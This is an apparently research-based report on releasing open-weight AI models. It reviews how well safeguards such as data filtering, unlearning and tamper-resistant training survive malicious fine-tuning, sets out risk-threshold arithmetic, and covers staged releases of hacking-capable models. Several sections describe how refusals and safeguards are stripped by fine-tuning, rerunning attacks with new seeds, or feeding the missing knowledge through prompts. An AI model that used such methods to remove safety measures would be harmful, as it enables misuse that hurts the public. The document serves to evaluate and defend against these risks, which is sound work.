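| Model | Refusals removed for testing | Trained for dangerous skills | Dangerous-capability scores published |
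|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes, in biology and hacking | Yes, before and after training |
| Code World Model | No | No | Yes, for the released version only |
| Inkling | Yes | None described | No |

Publishing scores carries some risk because they may show attackers which model to choose. OpenAI had a similar worry about publishing its method, but decided that a general description was safe enough and kept the altered weights private. Thinking Machines could do the same for Inkling. Without the scores, an outsider can't estimate p or tell whether "comparable to existing open-weight models" means well below them or slightly above them.

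## Safeguards that must survive in published weights

If tests show that a model's weights would be too dangerous to publish, the developer can keep them private or try to build a model that is harder to misuse. Filters and account bans don't solve this problem, because anyone running published weights can leave those safeguards out. UK AISI still sees some value in releasing filters with the weights, since the filters can prevent accidents and some unskilled misuse.

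Because d is zero for published weights, a safeguard inside them can reduce risk only by lowering p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or by discouraging attempts. It also has to keep working after an attacker has trained the model further. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or much harder. Researchers often measure durability in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly.

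Fine-tuning can remove ordinary trained refusals within a few steps. Researchers have tried three sturdier approaches: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, removing dangerous knowledge after training (unlearning), and training the model to resist tampering.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. Unwanted knowledge is hard to remove with later training, so developers filter the pretraining data to try to keep the model from learning it.

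*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For safety, the researchers measured the models' knowledge of this biology with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless material.

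They began by having another model list key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on these subjects. They kept every training document with fewer than two of the terms, which settled more than 90% of cases with little computing. A small classifier could then judge the remaining documents by their content. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, including many harmless ones. This removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

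A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing biology knowledge. Altering the models' internal activity as they ran was the only attack that did surprisingly well. It raised scores on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the other version, so the models may have been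 learning test-taking tricks instead of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss in abilities unrelated to biology, which they measured with tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the models were small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Standard tests could also miss some effects of removing one document in twelve from the training data.

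The attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a seven-figure budget, could afford thousands of these runs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run 100 can run thousands more. They argue that good training data may be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much an attacker would need to spend on data to undo the filtering.

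### When the missing facts are in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular biology paper. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

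Adding an unlearning method called circuit breaking to the filtered models largely closed this gap. But none of the researchers' defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

A model may not add much by reading a passage that the user can find with a search engine, but finding the right passage can be the hard part. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search for information in their field better than beginners do, and suggest the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large models. If they are right, filtering would make a model less useful to a novice even with the whole internet available.

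OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data, but Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues as finding this ineffective. One possible reason is that OpenAI gave the model a browser for its biology tests, so it could look up some of what the filter had removed. The filters may also have differed in scope, and Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic. Developers rarely publish how much they remove, which makes it difficult to compare models.

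O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, using scientific documents that Claude had rewritten with errors. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test.

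### Filtering a skill

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in few documents, and less well on tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack with prompts. They speculate that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but doesn't need to know a dangerous fact to withhold it.

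Hacking is different again because it draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot AI published a rare comparison when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, before releasing the weights the following month. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. The company traced this to security material in the data for a middle phase of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

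Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results alongside those of two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
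|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

With the security data, K3.1 Pro gained 57 percentage points over K3. Removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement therefore came from something Moonshot left in, probably the general training in code and long tasks. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find errors and test its own fixes already has many of the skills it needs to write an exploit.

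However, this tested only late filtering, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Filtering from the start might remove more of the skill, but it might also damage the model's ability to write secure code. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and give offensive and defensive hacking as their example of closely linked abilities.

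Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models. In December 2026, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) adds that K3.1 Pro completed a full attack on one small corporate network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Each successful attack cost about $42.

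The networks had no active defenders, and two newer OpenAI models had completed the hardest one, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed. So Moonshot's claim about relative position holds up. But K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to modify it. Even after filtering, the published model can carry out a long intrusion.

### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can apply unlearning to a finished model instead of repeating an expensive pretraining run. Circuit breaking, for example, trains small additions to the weights on two sets of text, one harmless and one hazardous. The training aims to preserve the model's internal activity on the harmless text and make its activity on the hazardous text unrelated to the original, so that the model can no longer use its hazardous knowledge.

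Circuit breaking can work well against prompts. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions before any tampering. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that contained no hazardous biology quickly made it ineffective. Che and colleagues had found the same weakness in the method they called representation rerouting, where a few fine-tuning steps recovered most of the lost knowledge.

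This quick recovery suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights. Qi and colleagues also find that unlearning methods often leave information easy to recover. A developer can still add unlearning to a filtered model, which has less of that knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, the combination resisted some attacks better than either method alone.

### Training a model to resist tampering

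Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard in place during later fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, tamper attack resistance (TAR). To restrict knowledge about weapons, TAR first pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

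A related method, RepNoise, also scrambles internal activity on harmful questions. In its developers' tests, the model still refused more than 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues reran these tests. For RepNoise, they ran each attack five times with the published model, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples. At two of the learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights), the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the unprotected Llama 2 model it came from. Rerunning the original attacks on TAR with different random seeds could also defeat it.

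The developers' results were reproducible, but a single run of an attack is weak evidence about the worst case. An attacker can run it five times and keep the most harmful model, just as a chat user can repeat a request until it works. Qi and colleagues also got very different results when they used other training software, slightly changed the attack settings, or reformatted the test prompts.

A good claim about a safeguard's durability is like the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model should similarly state which attacks the testers tried, with what resources and for how long.

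### Later tests of durability

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched much harder for attacks that work. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, they used software to try 40 combinations of settings. They then picked the most harmful result from the runs that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

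Without that last condition, a tampered model can look more dangerous than it is. One version of Qwen3-8B scored high for harmfulness even though its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. It complied with harmful requests but was probably too damaged to be much help with them.

Harmfulness scores ran from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack that met the condition on general ability. TAR lowered the highest score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. Before any attack, though, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

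The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences that they tuned further did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and made 2% of the training data harmful. One, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences.

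The weaker attack resembles a customer getting a few bad examples past the checks on a hosted fine-tuning service. These defences may therefore be more useful on such a service, where the provider can also limit training and inspect the data, than in published weights, where an attacker has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, so their results don't contradict the case for filtering facts out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* has the stronger result, but its own team chose the attacks. Its models are public, so others can test stronger ones. Casper and colleagues say developers of defences added after pretraining often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

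Most tests also measure a model only before and after an attack. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score. This distinguishes a safeguard that fails after 50 steps from one that lasts for 5,000, even if both have failed by the end.

### UK AISI's ranking and the open problems

UK AISI's safeguards researchers consider training data curation and full-access audits the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. Filtering the training data reduces the risk, and an audit measures what remains by letting testers modify the model as well as prompt it. The researchers see tamper-resistant fine-tuning as an area for future progress because current methods can fail within minutes, after fine-tuning on dozens of examples.

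UK AISI calls its ratings best guesses. It also helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its support for filtering is not independent evidence. But the ranking fits other teams' results, at least for factual knowledge.

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems, including how to filter training data at scale. Larger models may learn more from each document, so a few harmful ones that slip through could matter more than they did at 6.9 billion parameters. Filters also have to work across languages, images and audio. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again. Even a perfect filter might not be enough if a model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents.

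Researchers don't yet know whether training after pretraining can ever remove knowledge deeply enough to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues suggest running these methods for longer, or during pretraining. Tests also need to cover pruning, merging and other changes besides fine-tuning. Testers can't try every combination, and it isn't clear which attacks they can safely skip.

Developers can also keep part of a model private through split deployment, in which users run some of the layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest on its servers. This preserves some control, but every exchange between the two adds delay, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the private part. Developers could also encrypt the model so that it runs only with their cooperation, but current methods handle models with only tens of millions of parameters.

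### What a release reviewer can credit

A reviewer deciding whether to approve the weights should base p on the model's score after malicious fine-tuning, with search tools available. That score already reflects any protection the safeguards still give, so subtracting more for them would count that protection twice. If the developer hasn't attacked its safeguards this way, the reviewer has no sound basis for crediting them.

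Data filtering can count as a safeguard for a defined body of factual knowledge if the model still performs poorly after fine-tuning on relevant text and with reference material in the prompt. None of the *Deep Ignorance* models passed that combined test. If the developer has also trained an unfiltered version, its score is a sensible upper estimate of the filtered model's capability until someone shows that an attacker can't restore the missing data. For K3.1 Pro, that would mean using the unfiltered version's 90.5% on the exploit test instead of the filtered version's 81%.

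Unlearning and tamper-resistant training may slow down the first person who tries to remove these safeguards, but not those who download a copy with the safeguards already removed. A reviewer can therefore count the delay only as extra time for defenders, and only if outside testers have measured it.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the upper estimate of p had to fall to a twelfth of its value before the developer could publish the weights. Moonshot's data removal lowered the success rate on its own exploit test by about a tenth. A reduction of that size could change a close decision, but it couldn't make a clearly dangerous model safe to publish.

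## Setting the limit: total risk, added risk and margin for error

The worked examples so far used an invented limit of one expected success a year at causing some serious harm. A real developer has to choose its own limit and decide whether it applies to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the harm people are likely to do with the model, while marginal risk is only what the release adds to the harm they could already do with other models and tools. A model with the same test scores can pass a limit on one and fail a limit on the other.

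### The case for counting only added risk

Suppose 10 in every 100 attempts at some fraud succeed with existing tools, and the same number succeed with a new model. A limit on total risk counts all 10 successes against the model, but withholding the model would prevent none of them, and everyone else would lose its benefits.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for judging open models by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. For criminals who might use an open model to write phishing emails, the steps would look like this:

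1. Describe the threat: who the criminals are, whom they target and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much phishing succeeds without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and two-step logins.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes phishing more common or more successful.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

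Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient for estimating the marginal risk of open models. They also found that studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 still described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. The report's definition of marginal risk allows for releases that reduce risk, for example by helping defenders.

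Marginal risk is still difficult to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with a proper control group, and the results were consistent with models making novices anywhere from somewhat less successful to more than twice as successful. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

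Added risk also depends on the baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared their maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with the leading open models. Someone using o3 for harm has to get past OpenAI's filters and may lose their account, so an open model with the same scores would still add risk. The fairer baseline is whatever an attacker can already use without a provider's controls, usually the best open model with its refusals removed.

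### How small additions accumulate

Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the invented series below, developers give each model a dangerous-capability test scored out of 100. They publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best one already available for download.

| Release | Best model already public | New model | Added | Within 3 points of the baseline? | Within a total limit of 20? |
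|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 20 | 22 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 28 | 30 | 2 | Yes | No |

After ten releases the score has tripled, and no developer has broken the rule. If s₀ is the starting score and sₙ the score after n releases, the additions sum to the whole rise:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀.

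If each release may add up to three points of risk, n releases can add up to 3n points, and risk rises faster when more developers release models more often.

One remedy is to freeze the baseline, for example by comparing every model with what was public on a fixed date. The sixth release then adds 12 points, measured from the start of the series, and clearly fails. Tse and colleagues recommend a looser approach, which is to periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed what the threshold should be. A busy company could easily put that review off without a date or a number.

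### When an equal model is already public

The usual reply is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equal one. Suppose the sixth release has put a model that scores 22 on the internet, and a developer has another model with the same score. Under the total limit, the developer would have to withhold its model, but attackers would use the one already online. The reply is correct about that one decision.

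It doesn't help the developer of the sixth release, whose model was better than any public model. It also fails if a developer cites models that rivals are expected to publish soon. Two companies could each publish because they expected the other to, even if neither would have published first.

Models that score equally may not be equally useful to an attacker. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those rates, $1,000 would pay for 80 runs with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A new open model that matches an old one but costs far less to run still adds risk, because attackers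 can try more often.

Limits on total risk and added risk work better together. A developer could publish a model if the upper estimate of its total risk is under the limit, or if it adds no risk beyond what is already public. The second condition needs care because a two-point rise can be smaller than the test's margin of error. Ten releases that each show "no measurable increase" can still add up to a large increase, so somebody has to track the total.

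### Why published weights need a lower limit

On a hosted service, a provider can tolerate a more capable model because it stops some of the attempts. Rearranging the formula for expected harm gives the highest acceptable chance of success per attempt:

p(max) = L / (N × (1 − d)).

L is the limit on expected successes, N is the number of attempts, and d is the share of would-be successes that the provider stops. With the earlier invented figures of one success a year, 200 attempts and d = 0.9, public chat is acceptable up to a p of 5%. For published weights, d is zero, so the highest acceptable p falls to 0.5%. If twice as many attackers try because they no longer risk getting caught, it falls to 0.25%.

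Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. An open release exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once, and the developer can't choose which ones to exclude. They add that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of *as-released* capability, since attackers can improve it. A developer that has tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of its model has already accounted for that improvement and shouldn't make a second allowance for it. It still needs the lower limit, because nobody will be stopping attempts at misuse.

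A limit on harm per year also doesn't account for how long the harm lasts if a developer underestimates it. Suppose a developer expects a model to cause one successful attack a year, but it causes 12. If a provider notices and withdraws the model after a month, there will have been about one successful attack. If the weights are public and the model stays useful to attackers for three years, there will be 36.

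The margin for error therefore has to cover what testers missed and what people will invent later. With the ceiling of 0.5%, a developer whose upper estimates are three times its best guesses needs a best guess below about 0.17%. If it expects better tools to double p during the model's useful life, the limit on its best guess falls to about 0.08%. These multipliers are made up, and there is no agreed method for choosing real ones, but writing them down lets a reviewer see how much the decision depends on them.

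Fine-tuning customers can weaken safeguards on hosted models too, so the contrast with open models can be overstated. Tse and colleagues add that a higher limit for a closed model assumes its developer is well run. They also suggest that limits for open models could rise over time as the wider community finds threats and builds defences. That may happen, but a developer should wait for evidence of those defences before raising its limit.

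### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is the fullest published attempt to set limits specifically for open weights. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote it with the model developer Z.AI. It rests on four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
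- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without safeguards, after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, through measures such as stronger computer security and checks on DNA orders.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Reviewers judge the factors together instead of testing each separately, then place the model in one of three zones.

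| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and the hosting sites | Restrict or stage the release, for example with an API or access for vetted researchers |
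| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company with a closed model in that zone can check customers' identities and filter what they do, but these measures stop working once the weights are public. In practice, a yellow rating means holding back unrestricted weights until the risk comes down. Z.AI held back the full weights of GLM-5.3 until safety evaluations were complete.

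The framework calls for retesting the affected parts after any material change to the model or its release, so a developer can't rely on an old classification. Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek R1 to show that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks. A safety result for a weaker reasoner may therefore not carry over to a stronger one.

The condition for green is demanding because it covers the versions attackers are likely to make. But the framework gives no units for the four factors and no way to add three of them and compare the sum with the fourth. So two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and neither could show where the other went wrong.

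Tse and colleagues note that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. Published weights reach every society at once, so a developer in a well-defended country can't rely on that country's defences. For harms that cross borders, such as a pandemic, the resilience of the least prepared places may matter most.

### Stating which attacker the limit assumes

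A limit on p means little unless it specifies whose attempt p describes. Zhang divides each of the six attacker attributes into tiers, mostly drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and hacking.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs that redefine what is possible |
| Knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
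| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Equipment and facilities | Whatever the public can get | Large facilities that can run for a long time |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, which gives 12,500 possible profiles. No developer can test them all, and many make little sense, but choosing a tier for each attribute makes explicit the assumptions that a label like "terrorist" leaves unstated. For example, a small extremist cell might have little money and poor facilities but plenty of knowledge and time.

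For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who could retrain a model and had a seven-figure computing budget, which puts the attacker in the fourth of five tiers for both technical skill and money. For Code World Model, Meta assumed an attacker without expertise in developing language models. Both companies concluded that their release added little risk, but Zhang writes that studies assuming different attackers measure added risk from different baselines.

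Zhang shows how far such results can diverge by citing a study of six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social performance. Each agency chose its own attributes to measure, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Something similar could happen with model releases, especially because major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about.

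For published weights, a developer often needs two profiles. One describes the person who removes the refusals, and it determines how hard the developer should train the model in its tests. The other describes the person who downloads the altered copy, and it determines who should try to use that copy in the tests. The profiles define only what p refers to, and Zhang leaves the acceptable level of risk to future work.

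### How many releases have the necessary tests

The limits described here need evidence that most developers don't publish. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation", meaning tests matched to those risks. Of the 37 open model families it reviewed, all released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of its criteria, and most met none.

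Stephen Casper co-wrote both this review and the earlier paper that found few tampering tests, so the two aren't fully independent. A review also can't include tests that companies kept private. But if most rival models lack suitable public tests, a developer that wants to claim a low marginal risk has to test those models too, because otherwise it would be comparing its own model's worst-case result with their ordinary scores.

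### The lag between open and closed models

The best closed models indicate roughly what open models will soon be able to do, and the lag between them affects both kinds of risk. In its July 2026 study, UK AISI gave models five tries at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.AI released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

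The US government's measurements are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, rated the model's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

Results for general ability vary more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier analysis with the same index found a lag of three months, so the lag has not shrunk on that measure. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag when the test questions were private.

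| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | Hacking | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| UK AISI, simulated network | Hacking | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months, from the release dates |
| CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months, from the release dates |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
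| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers may have trained on public test questions or similar material, which would make open models look closer to closed models than they are. CAISI found a sign of this with GLM-5.2. Z.AI placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another.

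Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, and neither institute reports having tried malicious fine-tuning.

A model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's tests and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Mythos Preview had come out only about two months earlier and was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. In July, it was unclear whether open models would make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, has since matched June's Mythos 5 on UK AISI's new simulated networks, a lag of about five months on that test.

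### What a shorter lag changes

UK AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a developer gives defenders three months of early access, a ten-month lag leaves them seven months to install the fixes, while a four-month lag leaves only one. When the lag is short, early access therefore has to start sooner and reach more defenders, and delaying a public chat release until its safeguards are perfect may protect people for only a few months.

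The effect on marginal risk is less obvious. Suppose publishing a frontier model's weights would add 12 successful attacks a year until somebody else published an equal model. The release would add about ten attacks with a ten-month lag and about four with a four-month lag. A shorter lag therefore seems to make publishing more acceptable, but only if the rival's release is certain and the developer's own release doesn't speed it up. Neither assumption is safe. Rivals can study the published weights and use the new public model as a higher baseline to justify their own release.

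Tse and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion, basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models well below it need only simplified evaluation, models level with it need standardised tests, and models beyond it need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. As open models catch up, fewer of them qualify for simplified evaluation. But this scale is relative too. If closed models improve quickly, open models can become more dangerous every year and still count as well below the frontier, so the scale also needs an absolute limit.

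### Fixing the limit before testing

Kembery and Reed advise committing to release conditions in advance, much as researchers in medicine and economics often write down how they will analyse a trial's data before they collect it. Zhang wants attacker profiles to be set in advance too. A developer could record the attacker, the baseline, the tests, the margin and the score that would stop the release. If it published that record, outsiders could check the decision. They can't do this for gpt-oss because OpenAI hasn't published its biology thresholds.

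Fixed limits can also go wrong. A test may become too easy, a rival may publish a stronger model during the process, or testers may come to doubt what a test measures, as with ProtocolQA. A company that still follows its original limits could publish a dangerous model because it passed a poor test. This is a good reason to use the combined judgement that Tse and colleagues recommend, although judgement also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to persuade itself to release a model.

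For published weights, a sensible compromise is to let new evidence block an approved release immediately, but to require more before a rejected release can go ahead. The developer would have to write down the new limit, explain why the old one was wrong, and run fresh tests against the new one. Some harmless models would come out a few months late, but the developer could still publish them.

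## Staged releases carried out in 2026

In 2026, three developers staged the release of models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders for nine weeks, then offered the public a model of the same class with hacking work blocked. Z.ai and Moonshot AI first offered hosted access to their models, then published the weights 14 and 12 days later, respectively.

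### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

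Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They used it to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source projects, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model before relying on them for a model like Mythos. This made sense because trusted users could explore the dangerous capability while the public tested the safeguards on a model where a safeguard's failure would matter less.

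| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, with high-risk requests blocked |
| June 9 | Existing partners | Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| August 21 | Customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning tool | Mythos 5, inside the tool |
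| October 6 | Security professionals who pass checks | Mythos 5.1 and other models, in three tiers |

By May 22, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

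Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, fixed far fewer flaws. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to them and knew of fixes for 97, according to a dashboard quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November 2, the dashboard from Anthropic (2026), which also covers flaws found by other Claude models, listed 5,087 reports and 629 fixes. The share with a known fix had doubled to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

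In May, Anthropic said the number of known fixes was low because many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Recency no longer explains the lack of fixes for the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those reports had led to no known fix by November. Some may not have needed one, because Anthropic sends many reports without an independent check and warns that they may include false positives.

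*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on the security blog Schneier on Security, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Instead, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check later that it hasn't changed the details.

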